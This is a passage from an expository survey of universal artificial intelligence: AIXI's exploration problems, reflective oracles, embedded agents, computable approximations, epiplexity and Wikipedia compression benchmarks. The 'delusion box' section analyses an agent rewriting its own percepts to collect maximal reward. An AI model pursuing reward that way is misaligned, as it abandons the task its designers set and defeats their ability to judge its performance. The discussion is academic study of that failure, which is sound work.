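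With a constant γ, an agent can meet the weak standard in deterministic computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter's agent normally follows the best policy for the first listed environment that fits its history. At each step n, with probability 1/n, it instead starts a burst of log n random actions. There are infinitely many bursts, and their length eventually exceeds any horizon, so the random actions eventually match the true environment's best policy for long enough to expose a bad model. The bursts take up only about 100 of the first million steps.

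This agent learns extremely slowly. If γ is 0.95, about 90% of the value lies in the next 45 steps, and bursts reach that length only after about 3 × 10^19 steps. Even then, a series of 45 random choices between two actions has about a one in 35 trillion chance of matching a given sequence. The agent is also incomputable, because no algorithm can find the first environment that fits.

### Thompson sampling

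A simpler way to explore goes back to a 1933 proposal by William Thompson. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one horizon, then updates the weights and draws again. With the dogmatic prior, about one draw in 101 comes from the ordinary mixture, so the agent eventually departs from π. If the punishment was imaginary, a single reward above 0 then rules out ν.

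*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that, for any countable class of environments containing the true one, the expected shortfall of a Thompson sampling agent from the optimal value tends to zero, whatever positive weights it started with. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the intuition. If the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than it can get in the true one, that environment loses weight when the agent receives less. An environment that predicts too little reward loses weight when the agent draws a better one and earns more than the first predicted.

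An agent whose expected shortfall converges to zero can still make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as their probability tends to zero. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Thompson sampling makes such mistakes forever, so it does not meet the strong standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later proved that a different agent, which explores at random, meets it with probability 1 if the agent's horizon is bounded.

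The proof for Thompson sampling gives no rate of convergence, and the agent can at first lose much more reward than a Bayesian planner. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.999, exactly one of 1,000 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayesian planner stays with the safe machine and gives up about 1 unit of reward. Thompson sampling looks for the best machine and gives up about 500.

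Permanent mistakes are a more serious problem. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try every trap, because any of them might contain a large reward. Once it is caught in a trap where every action earns 0, all actions are equally good, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. Leike and colleagues therefore add a second theorem for environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. If switching to the best policy at any point eventually regains most of the value, and the discounting is well behaved, the agent's average loss per step tends to zero.

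Other exploration rules have similar drawbacks. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore described in 2013, alternates Bayesian planning with phases that seek as much information as possible. It meets the weak standard if its horizon grows more slowly than its age, but Leike and Hutter point out that it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) study agents that act on the most favourable hypothesis still available, and prove their result only for finite and compact classes of environments. I don't expect a better rule to remove the conflict, because an agent may have no evidence that distinguishes a real trap from an imaginary one before it tests them.

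### An agent outside its world

Even with perfect exploration, AIXI could not learn that it is part of the world. Its hypotheses are all programs, but AIXI is incomputable, so none of them can contain it.

A program in AIXI's mixture can describe a world that contains a computer and predict that rewards stop when something crushes the computer. But AIXI's formula still chooses actions for the steps after the accident, because each later maximum is defined as if the same planner were still working. The formula therefore cannot represent damage to the planner. The closest thing to death in the mixture is a program that stops producing percepts, and researchers disagree about whether this represents death at all.

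AIXI cannot represent another AIXI either, because an environment that contains one is also incomputable. Game theorists had already faced a similar difficulty. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players of an endlessly repeated game who each plan optimally under their own prior. If every player gives the others' actual policies some positive probability (a "grain of truth"), play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing policy alone.

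*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best reply under any prior over these policies is also one of these policies, so two such planners have a grain of truth. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, the best reply is no longer among the policies considered. A Bayesian planner usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers possible, so it is hard to find a large class of policies that contains its own best replies.

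### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues propose a solution that uses a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. This one reports whether a given machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, even if that machine can consult the oracle too.

The oracle avoids a paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs whichever the oracle calls less likely. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and neither answer is false.

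Suppose the hypotheses are all programs that can query the oracle. The mixture over these programs is equivalent to another such program, and an optimal planner is also equivalent to one. The planner chooses between two actions by querying the oracle about which has the higher value, and if the values are equal, it can use a random answer. The class therefore contains Bayesian agents that plan with priors over the class itself, and such an agent can give positive weight to an environment that contains other agents of the same kind.

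Leike and colleagues also prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. The random answers remove enough information that no program can use the oracle to decide which programs halt.

Dogmatic priors remain a problem even with a grain of truth. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. Either player could win every round by changing its policy, but with suitable dogmatic priors neither ever changes. If the agents use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing nearly the best reply tends to 1 in any computable environment with several agents.

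This solution requires all the agents to share an oracle, because the class of hypotheses depends on a particular one. The agents can only approximate that oracle, and those that explore by Thompson sampling still enter traps. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), the longer version of the 2016 paper, also acknowledges that the earlier version did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem fully correctly.

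### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent with a reflective oracle can model other agents as capable as itself, but it still treats its own policy as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mostly at Google that includes Hutter, drops this separation. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Because each hypothesis also describes how the agent changes, it could in principle include damage to the agent.

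An embedded agent's own choice can be evidence about what other agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Standard game theory treats the other copy's choice as fixed, so defecting always scores higher. An embedded agent might instead expect its copy to make the same choice it does with probability q. Its expected score is then 3q if it cooperates and 5 − 4q if it defects, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7.

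The universal prior favors such correlations. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, specifying two unrelated agents of that size in a universe takes about 2,000 bits, while specifying two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. The paper proves that under this prior, an agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

The framework's agents have a grain of truth because their hypotheses use reflective oracles, which also means the agents are no easier to compute. The framework also requires evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. Under the more orthodox causal decision theory, an agent considers only what an action would cause.

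The convergence theorem guarantees something weaker than an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Each agent ends up playing a near-best response to its own beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong about the consequences of actions it never takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates because it expects its partner to mirror any defection never tests that expectation.

### Reward and the delusion box

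An agent that predicts perfectly and explores enough can still pursue the wrong thing. AIXI maximises the reward in its percepts, whatever produces it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device in the environment that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before receiving them.

Suppose the chess program from the earlier example wins half its games and each game takes 40 moves, so it earns an average reward of 1/80 per step. With the box it can earn 1 at every step, so AIXI uses the box as soon as it has enough evidence that the box works. Its predictions are correct, and better prediction would only lead it to the box sooner. Using the box raises its Legg–Hutter score, because the score depends only on the reward the agent receives.

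Ring and Orseau argue that changing the goal often doesn't help. An agent that wants certain observations can use the box to produce them, and one that wants to predict correctly can use it to make its percepts trivially predictable. Their exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, because percepts it writes itself teach it nothing about the environment. But such an agent has no reason to do what its designers want, such as playing chess well, unless doing so gives it information.

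### When a hypothesis stops predicting

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts. The paper proves that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future have little effect on its value. For goals that depend only on the infinite future, such as keeping a light on infinitely often, an optimal policy often doesn't exist.

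A utility function is defined on complete histories, but some programs in the mixture stop partway. A predictor can ignore the missing probability, but an agent has to assign it a value. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each time the environment has a 1/2 chance of stopping before it gives the reward. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so always choosing the safe action has a total value of 1.

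If stopping means death, with no further reward, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. If we instead scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, as Solomonoff did for prediction, the risk drops out of the calculation and the risky policy is worth 2. The agent's choice therefore depends on a convention that did not affect the regret bound.

Wyeth and Hutter also propose interpreting the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. The agent then assigns that probability the value of the worst history that could still follow. This gives the usual value of 2/3 when the lowest possible reward is 0, but a different value when rewards can be negative. If every step has a negative reward and death has a reward of 0, an agent that interprets the missing probability as the chance of death has a reason to seek death, but an agent that assumes the worst does not.

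Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. This seems right, since a program can run forever without printing anything for reasons unrelated to the agent's survival. The ignorance interpretation also makes values somewhat easier to approximate, though it cannot express every utility function that the death interpretation allows. However, it makes the agent pessimistic, so the agent avoids actions merely because some hypotheses give no prediction for them.

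The designer also has to write the utility function. Histories include actions, so the function could exclude any percepts that arrive after the agent has used a delusion box. But this works only if the designer can specify which histories involve such a box, including boxes nobody foresaw.

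## Approximating the ideals with finite computation

The universal prior ignores running time. A program that takes a billion years to print the data has the same weight as one of equal length that finishes in a second. Most attempts to make Solomonoff induction or AIXI usable therefore begin by giving slow programs less weight or cutting them off.

### Levin's measure and Levin search

Levin proposed adding the logarithm of running time to program length, so that an ℓ-bit program that runs for t steps costs

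ℓ + log₂ t.

To find the Levin complexity of a string, add each program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time in steps, and take the lowest sum among the programs that print the string. Doubling the running time raises the sum by one, as does adding one bit to the program. Suppose a 10-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps and a 25-bit program that runs for 2^4 steps are the only ones that print a string. Their sums are 30 and 29, so the string's Levin complexity is 29, while its Kolmogorov complexity is 10, the length of the shorter program.

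Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is computable. A program that contains the string and prints it gives an upper bound, and only finitely many combinations of program and running time would give a lower value, so an algorithm can try them all. For a typical 1,000-bit string, that could take about 2^1000 steps.

Levin search, published in 1973, uses the same trade-off to solve problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. In phase k of the search, it runs every program of k bits or fewer, allows each ℓ-bit program 2^(k−ℓ) steps, and checks any answers. If both programs above solve the problem, the 25-bit one finishes in phase 29, before the 10-bit one, which would finish in phase 30. By Kraft's inequality, phase k takes at most 2^k steps, so the search through phase 29 takes fewer than 2^30 steps, or about a billion, plus the time spent checking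 answers.

Running the 25-bit program directly would take only 16 steps, so the search can be 67 million times slower. This factor depends on the length of the program, not the size of the problem, so Levin search is as fast as the best possible method up to a constant factor. The theorem is strong but usually useless in practice, because the factor doubles with each additional bit of program length.

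### The speed prior and AIXItl

Jürgen Schmidhuber applied this idea to prediction in 2002. His speed prior favours short programs and also halves a program's contribution whenever the time it needs to print the data doubles. Very slow programs then contribute so little that an algorithm can calculate the prior as accurately as we like.

By Putnam's argument, a computable predictor can't be universal, and this one has a weaker regret bound. Its regret against a program is below a constant plus the logarithm of the program's running time, instead of below a constant alone. For a program that needs n² steps to print n symbols, the extra term is 2 log₂ n, or only about 40 bits after a million symbols. For a program that needs 2^n steps, the extra term is n bits, so the bound guarantees nothing better than treating every bit as a fair coin flip.

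Hutter's time-bounded agent, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and stops each one after t steps per decision. Every program returns an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. A program could get its action chosen by overestimating the reward, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only programs that provably never overestimate. At each step it runs the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. No agent within the same limits does better when judged by these provable estimates.

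Each decision takes about t × 2^l operations. A length limit of l = 100 bits is too short for most useful programs, but even if every program ran for only one step, a computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about 40,000 years to make one decision.

### MC-AIXI-CTW: a small set of models and a sampled future

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. They replaced AIXI's mixture over all programs with context-tree weighting, an existing method for predicting bits. They also replaced AIXI's exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs already used.

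A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits. One tree might use no past bits, while another might use the last bit and, only if it was a 1, the bit before it. In each context, the tree's probability of a 1 is (ones seen + 1/2)/(bits seen + 1). There are 26 trees that use at most the last three bits and 458,330 that use at most the last five. Context-tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth, giving less weight to trees that take more bits to describe. The calculation is exact and fast because the trees share most of their parts and each new bit affects only one node at each depth.

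Suppose the trees can use at most the previous bit, and the data after an initial 1 are 01010101. The tree that uses no earlier bits gives these eight bits a probability of about 0.0011, and the tree that uses the previous bit gives them 0.0748. The two trees started with equal weights, so the second now has 98.6% of the weight, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.89 that the next bit is 0.

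To choose an action, the agent samples many possible futures from this predictor and records the average reward that follows each action. It samples promising actions more often, but still tries those it has sampled less. Within each simulated future, it updates the predictor on the simulated percepts, as AIXI's formula requires, then reverses the updates.

The table shows what the agent needed for near-optimal play in five of the eight small games that Veness and colleagues used.

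| Game | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| Noughts and crosses, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

In Tiger, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the gold has a reward of 30, but the agent starts on a chair, can only hear the tiger while seated, and must stand up before opening a door.

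Extended Tiger also shows how much the planner contributes. When Veness and colleagues kept the predictor but replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tries each first action and then acts at random, the average reward per step fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In the other seven games, the simpler planner did as well or nearly as well, which they attribute to their modest choice of games, where learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

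They also tested the agent on a version of Pacman in which it sees only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The agent's main weakness is its set of models. In Pacman, its predictions used at most the previous 96 bits, which is fewer than four steps at 26 bits per step. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. Full Bayesian exploration also required too much computation, so they made the agent take some actions at random, on a fixed schedule. In Pacman, more than a third of its actions were still random after 100,000 steps.

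*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* nevertheless calls context-tree weighting an efficient approximation of Solomonoff induction. Both are mixtures that favour simple hypotheses and have low regret against each of them. But a short program can print a sequence with a 1 at every prime position, which no tree of limited depth can predict exactly. The experiments therefore show that AIXI's design can work with a small set of models, but they provide little evidence about what it would do with a large one.

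### AIQI: predicting returns instead of observations

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that needs neither a model of its environment nor a planner. AIQI predicts only its return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps. It does this for each possible action, assuming it will go on behaving as it does now. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability τ it acts at random. Choosing better actions raises later returns, and the predictor learns from these.

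The predictor is a Bayesian mixture, as in AIXI, but it has to learn from delayed data because the return from step t is unknown until H steps of rewards have arrived. AIQI therefore inserts past returns into its history only every N steps, where N is at least H, and uses N separate predictors in rotation. With H = N = 3, the predictor for step 10 uses the returns from steps 7, 4 and 1. The latest depends on the rewards at steps 7, 8 and 9, which the agent has already received.

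Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance ε, suitable settings bring the agent's value within ε of the best possible value and keep it there, with probability 1. The theorem's settings are demanding. With γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.1, one action in 2,000 is random, returns are summed over 149 steps and rounded to one of 2,000 levels, and each predictor reads returns 226 steps apart.

The proof also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture must include the true probabilities of the agent's own returns. These depend on the agent's behaviour, and so on the mixture itself. Reflective oracles can provide such a mixture, but then the agent is incomputable, like AIXI. As with Thompson sampling, an agent caught in a trap still counts as optimal.

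AIQI can fail where AIXI would succeed if AIQI learns from another player's behaviour. Suppose a game lasts several steps. Choosing action 1 at every step earns a reward of 1 at the end, starting with any other action earns 0.2, and starting with action 1 but later switching earns nothing. When the player AIQI observes starts with action 1, it keeps choosing it to the end only a tenth of the time. AIQI therefore learns that starting with action 1 is worth 0.1 and prefers another action. An agent with a model of the game could work out that it should choose action 1 every time.

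Kim and Lee also tested a computable version that uses context-tree weighting, in biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a small grid world. It earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in all three for the same computing time. But they limited MC-AIXI-CTW to as few as 40 simulated futures per decision, and they note that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

### Neural networks as approximations

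A neural network can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture without listing the hypotheses. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and co-authors trained networks on the outputs of random programs to do this. The earlier machine with four programs shows why this should work. If we repeatedly run it on random input, 33 out of 34 outputs that begin with 110 continue with a 1. Predicting the true probabilities minimises average log loss, so the best possible network assigns probability 33/34 to a 1 after 110, as the mixture does.

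With a universal machine, the same procedure leads towards Solomonoff's predictor. But some random programs never stop, so whoever generates the data has to limit how long each program runs. The network then learns a time-limited version of the universal prior, and only as well as its size and training allow. Nobody can measure how far the network remains from the unlimited prior, because that prior is incomputable.

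Ordinary networks may have a similar bias without special training data. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment in which Chris Mingard and co-authors (2025) drew the weights of a fully connected network at random and recorded which Boolean function it computed. A Boolean function takes a list of yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no. A function with seven inputs, for example, can be written as a table of 128 answers, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 such tables.

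A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is its complexity as measured by a Lempel–Ziv compressor related to LZ78. A function that is simpler by 20 bits is therefore about a million times as likely. If all functions were equally likely, almost every draw would give a complicated one. The choice of distribution for the weights made little difference, and other measures of complexity gave similar results.

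Mingard and co-authors suggest that this bias would help explain why trained networks generalise, if real data are simple in the same sense. They see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, since the network can in principle represent every function but is exponentially biased towards simple ones. They measured the bias for random networks and Boolean functions, so the result doesn't show that a language model has the same prior.

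### Does every predictor count as an approximation?

The following construction supports Sterkenburg's objection that any computable predictor would count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. We can design a universal machine that runs a chosen predictor, however bad, when given a very short input, and starts every other program only after a long delay. If we stop the search before the delay ends, the "approximation" consists of that predictor alone.

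He thinks it is interesting that Mingard and co-authors found a bias shared by certain networks and a popular type of compressor, but that calling this bias a proxy for the universal prior adds nothing. It would be more useful to ask which data the bias suits.

It is best to fix the machine and the limits on program length and running time before looking at any predictor. One can then form the mixture of all programs of at most l bits that print the data within t steps. Raising either limit can only add programs, so the mixture's total log loss on any data never increases. Its regret against each program within the limits is at most that program's length. Most predictors do not meet this regret bound. For example, one that always assigns probability 1/2 loses a million bits on a string of a million ones, while a program that prints the string might be a few dozen bits long.

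With this restriction, "approximation" means low regret against a stated set of programs, which can be tested. Context-tree weighting has low regret against its trees, and we could test the networks trained on random programs in the same way. But the restriction sacrifices most of what Solomonoff's theory was meant to provide. We still have to justify the choice of machine and limits, and Sterkenburg is right that this means defending a particular inductive bias.

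### Epiplexity: what a limited observer can learn

Limited computation also changes how much there is to learn from data. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules and a short training algorithm. The trained network is the output of a fairly short program, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low even though its weights take up megabytes.

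Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that counts what such a system has learned. They start from the two-part code and add a time limit. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities for the data X and draw samples within T steps, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)],

which is the program's length plus its expected log loss. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, and its expected log loss is their time-bounded entropy. Tosses of a biased coin have low epiplexity, because a short program that states the bias is the best available model, and high time-bounded entropy, because the individual tosses remain unpredictable.

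The earlier example of a short random seed stretched into a long string shows why the time limit matters. If the seed has 256 bits, the string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, and its Levin complexity is also low because a fast program can contain the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, such strings have nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

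They find it harder to prove that any data have high epiplexity. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they show that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but their measurements on some natural data suggest much faster growth.

One way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network and add up how far its loss on each new piece of data exceeds the final network's loss on the same piece. If the losses during training are 8, 5, 4 and 4 bits and the final network's loss is 4 bits on every piece, the estimate is 5 bits. The estimate is low for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls at once. This method is a heuristic, and a more rigorous one encodes the training of a second network on samples from the first, but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The heuristic's estimates are typically several times larger, though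 the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that each update based on their own state and the states of their two neighbours. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The networks quickly learned rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. They made no progress on rule 30, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity was almost zero. On rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

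These figures measure what the networks extract through training. That may be the more useful quantity, but the definition is based on the minimum over all programs with the same time limit. A short program can simulate any of the three rules with 3,072 cell updates per example, far less computation than a large network uses. If T allows that many updates, the program predicts every row perfectly, so by definition both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are low for all three rules.

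A second experiment used records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. The total Shannon information is the same in either order, but with enough computation, networks trained on the position-first format had a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues suggest that reconstructing the moves from the position requires a deeper understanding of the board. If so, a network with a worse compression score can have learned more than one with a better score on the same games. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has acquired, and that this structure may not be useful for a given task.

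## Compression as a test of intelligence: prizes and language models

Legg–Hutter scores and Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, but the size of a compressed file is easy to measure. Since 2006, programmers have competed to compress the first billion bytes of one copy of English Wikipedia. More recently, researchers have measured how well language models compress text and compared this with their scores on other tests. This work bears on the empirical claim that better compressors are more capable.

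### Why text

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney maintains the main ranking, the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, to encourage research in artificial intelligence and language processing. A program that transcribes speech has to rate "recognize speech" as more likely than "reckon eyes peach", which sounds almost the same. A text compressor also has to estimate how likely phrases are, because it saves bits by giving likely phrases high probabilities.

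Mahoney's *Data Compression Explained* (2010) treats compression as an artificial intelligence problem. His argument uses Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Suppose a program could calculate the correct probability of every possible written conversation. It could then find the probability that a person asked question Q would give answer A by dividing the probability of Q followed by A by the probability of Q alone. If the program chose its answers with these probabilities, it would respond just as people do, and the judge could only guess.

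This argument works for a perfect model of human conversation, although such a model would also reproduce human mistakes. It doesn't show how much closer a real program gets to passing the test by saving another megabyte.

In 2006 Hutter founded the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia. Its FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, uses a passage about markup languages, with twelve words removed, to show how understanding saves bits. Someone who knew no English could guess that two gaps before the word "documents" contain "HTML" and "XML", since the passage has already used both words in that position. A reader of English could also supply the word "two" where the passage announces a number of types and then lists them. Only someone who knew the subject would guess "SGML". Each kind of knowledge lets a compressor assign the missing words a higher probability, which shortens the file.

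The amount a compressor saves by solving a problem depends on how many bits the answer would otherwise take to encode, which can have little to do with how hard the problem is. Suppose an article of 5,000 characters compresses to 0.85 bits per character, or 4,250 bits in total, and ends by naming which of four equally likely suspects committed a crime. Solving the case would save 2 bits, or about 0.05% of the total, while learning how Wikipedia formats its dates could save more.

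### The Hutter Prize

Entrants to the Hutter Prize originally had to compress a file of 100 million bytes. In 2020 Hutter replaced it with enwik9, the billion-byte file that Mahoney uses. An entrant submits a compressor, a program that turns enwik9 into an archive, and the archive must recreate the file exactly when run without any input. The score is the size of the archive plus the size of the compressor. Each program may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk, and has about 50 hours on the prize's test machine. It may not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip developers usually use to train neural networks.

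The archive includes the decompressor, so moving information from the data into the program saves nothing. The compressor's size also counts, because otherwise an entrant could prepare the archive in advance with unlimited computing power and submit a program that merely prints it.

The prize could instead penalise slow programs, as Levin's measure does, but a program that ran for 30 days rather than one second would then lose only about 21 bits, or less than three bytes. Hutter therefore uses a fixed time limit, also because he wants people without expensive computers to be able to compete.

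Entrants must reproduce the file exactly, including its spelling errors. They all face the same noise, so this rule shouldn't reward memorising it, and some errors have a pattern. Typists using certain national keyboards confuse y and z, for instance, so a compressor that learned which articles they write could predict some of their mistakes. A program that ignores errors can also compete by adding a list of corrections at the end.

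An entry to the Hutter Prize that improves the record by 1% earns 1% of a nominal €500,000, and smaller improvements earn nothing. The 2019 baseline was 116,673,681 bytes. According to the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, four winning entries had cut this to 110,793,128 bytes by September 2024, a reduction of 5% in five years. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set that record with a program called fx2-cmix, and the prize's page still listed it as the record in June 2026.

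In August 2026, *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (Bowery, 2026) described a tool to help the prize's judges cope with a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries. One newer submission, *cmix-obias*, works within the prize's limits by making an earlier program 76% faster and using the time saved for a larger neural network. It also adds a second network, trained in advance, whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes.

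### What the winning programs exploit

Programs in the cmix family combine the forecasts of many small predictors, each based on a different part of the preceding text. A mixer gives more weight to the predictors that have recently done well in similar places. Like context-tree weighting, this avoids choosing a single model, but the programmers select the predictors by hand.

They also rearrange the file before compressing it. The notes for *fx2-cmix* list a new way of transforming Wikipedia's format, a revised dictionary method and a different order for the articles. These techniques depend on knowing which file the program will receive. The prize's rules allow this, even if the program fails on every other file.

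In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) doubts that a better score means more intelligence. He points out that the winning programs often exploit formatting and the conventions of English Wikipedia, and that nobody knows how much of their success comes from grammar or meaning. He also thinks it must be possible to build programs that are heavily overfitted to enwik9.

The Hutter Prize FAQ argues that about 75% of the file is ordinary text, and that major progress will come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data, not from coding thousands of rules by hand. Such programs should compress other text well too. This is plausible for large improvements but less so for the 1% improvements that the prize has rewarded, because a programmer could save that much by exploiting the file's layout. Running each winner on a different collection of text would show how much of its gain carries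 over, but the score doesn't include such a test.

### A network that learns while it compresses

Mahoney's ranking uses the same file as the prize but allows any hardware and running time. It counts the decompressor's size but not the compressor's, which probably explains why fx2-cmix's result is about 0.4 megabytes smaller there. The table combines results from Mahoney's March 2026 list with later ones from the Tom's Hardware article *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*.

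| Program | Total size (megabytes) | Bits per byte | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 | 2.58 | Refers back to repeated strings |
| CTW | 212.0 | 1.70 | Context-tree weighting |
| fx2-cmix | 110.4 | 0.88 | Mixes many predictors |
| NNCP v3.2 | 107.3 | 0.86 | Transformer |
| tufazip | 105.4 | 0.84 | Transformer |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | 89.4 | 0.71 | Mixes a Transformer with hand-built predictors |

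Bellard (2021), in *NNCP v2*, had already set a record on this file with a single GPU, using a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026), from the company Tufa Labs, develops the same approach and reports a total of 105,388,353 bytes, the best result for any program whose only predictor is a neural network.

The network in tufazip has 163 million weights. At two bytes each, they would take up 326 megabytes, three times the size of the whole compressed file. The program avoids storing them by using prequential coding, in which the encoder and decoder train identical copies of a network as they go. Tufazip's network reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains on each one after predicting it.

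Both copies must carry out exactly the same calculations, which is also a concern for programs that run on ordinary processors. *cmix-obias*, for example, includes a three-second test of whether a processor approximates division exactly as the decoder requires.

He's first version began with an untrained network and reached a total of 105.98 megabytes. To reduce the space lost to poor early predictions, the second version includes a small starter network, trained beforehand and stored in 4.33 megabytes, or about one bit per weight. The program copies the starter's two layers repeatedly to fill the full network's twelve layers, and each layer then learns separately. The total fell by 0.59 megabytes even though it now included the starter. If nothing else changed, the starter saved about 4.9 megabytes in the rest of the archive.

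According to Tom's Hardware, tufazip compressed worse when Wikipedia's markup had its own tokens, and it did better with a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens than with 8,000 or 16,000. This suggests that tufazip depends less than fx2-cmix on rules tailored to the file, although He still chose its settings by testing them on Wikipedia text.

The program is ineligible for the Hutter Prize because it needs two Nvidia B200 data-centre processors and takes more than seven days each to compress and restore the file. It ranked second when He submitted it in early September 2026 but had fallen to thirteenth by 19 November. All twelve programs above it combine a Transformer with hand-built predictors. The leader, cmix-neif 2.0, needed 49 hours on four cores of an ordinary server processor.

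The best total on Mahoney's list fell by 17% between March and November 2026. In the prize's FAQ, Hutter had predicted improvements of at most about 1% a year for the next two decades, but his prediction was for programs that meet the prize's stricter limits.

These results also make it harder to use human prediction as a threshold. The FAQ concludes from Shannon's estimates of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character that people might be able to compress enwik9 to 75 megabytes. It suggests that most people would consider a program generally intelligent if it compressed this file better than people could. cmix-neif, at 0.71 bits per byte, is already near the lower end of Shannon's range. But Shannon's subjects guessed ordinary English without capitals or punctuation, and a quarter of enwik9 consists of links, tables and markup, which are often easier to predict than prose. A program could therefore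 reach 75 megabytes while predicting prose worse than a person does.

### The cost of a large model

Hutter's size rule has a more serious drawback for anyone who wants to measure current AI systems. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the writer Gwern Branwen objects that the rule excludes the very large models with which AI has made most of its recent progress. He considers a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits on each byte of text. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the larger model has to compress

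8 × 10¹² / 0.01 = 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

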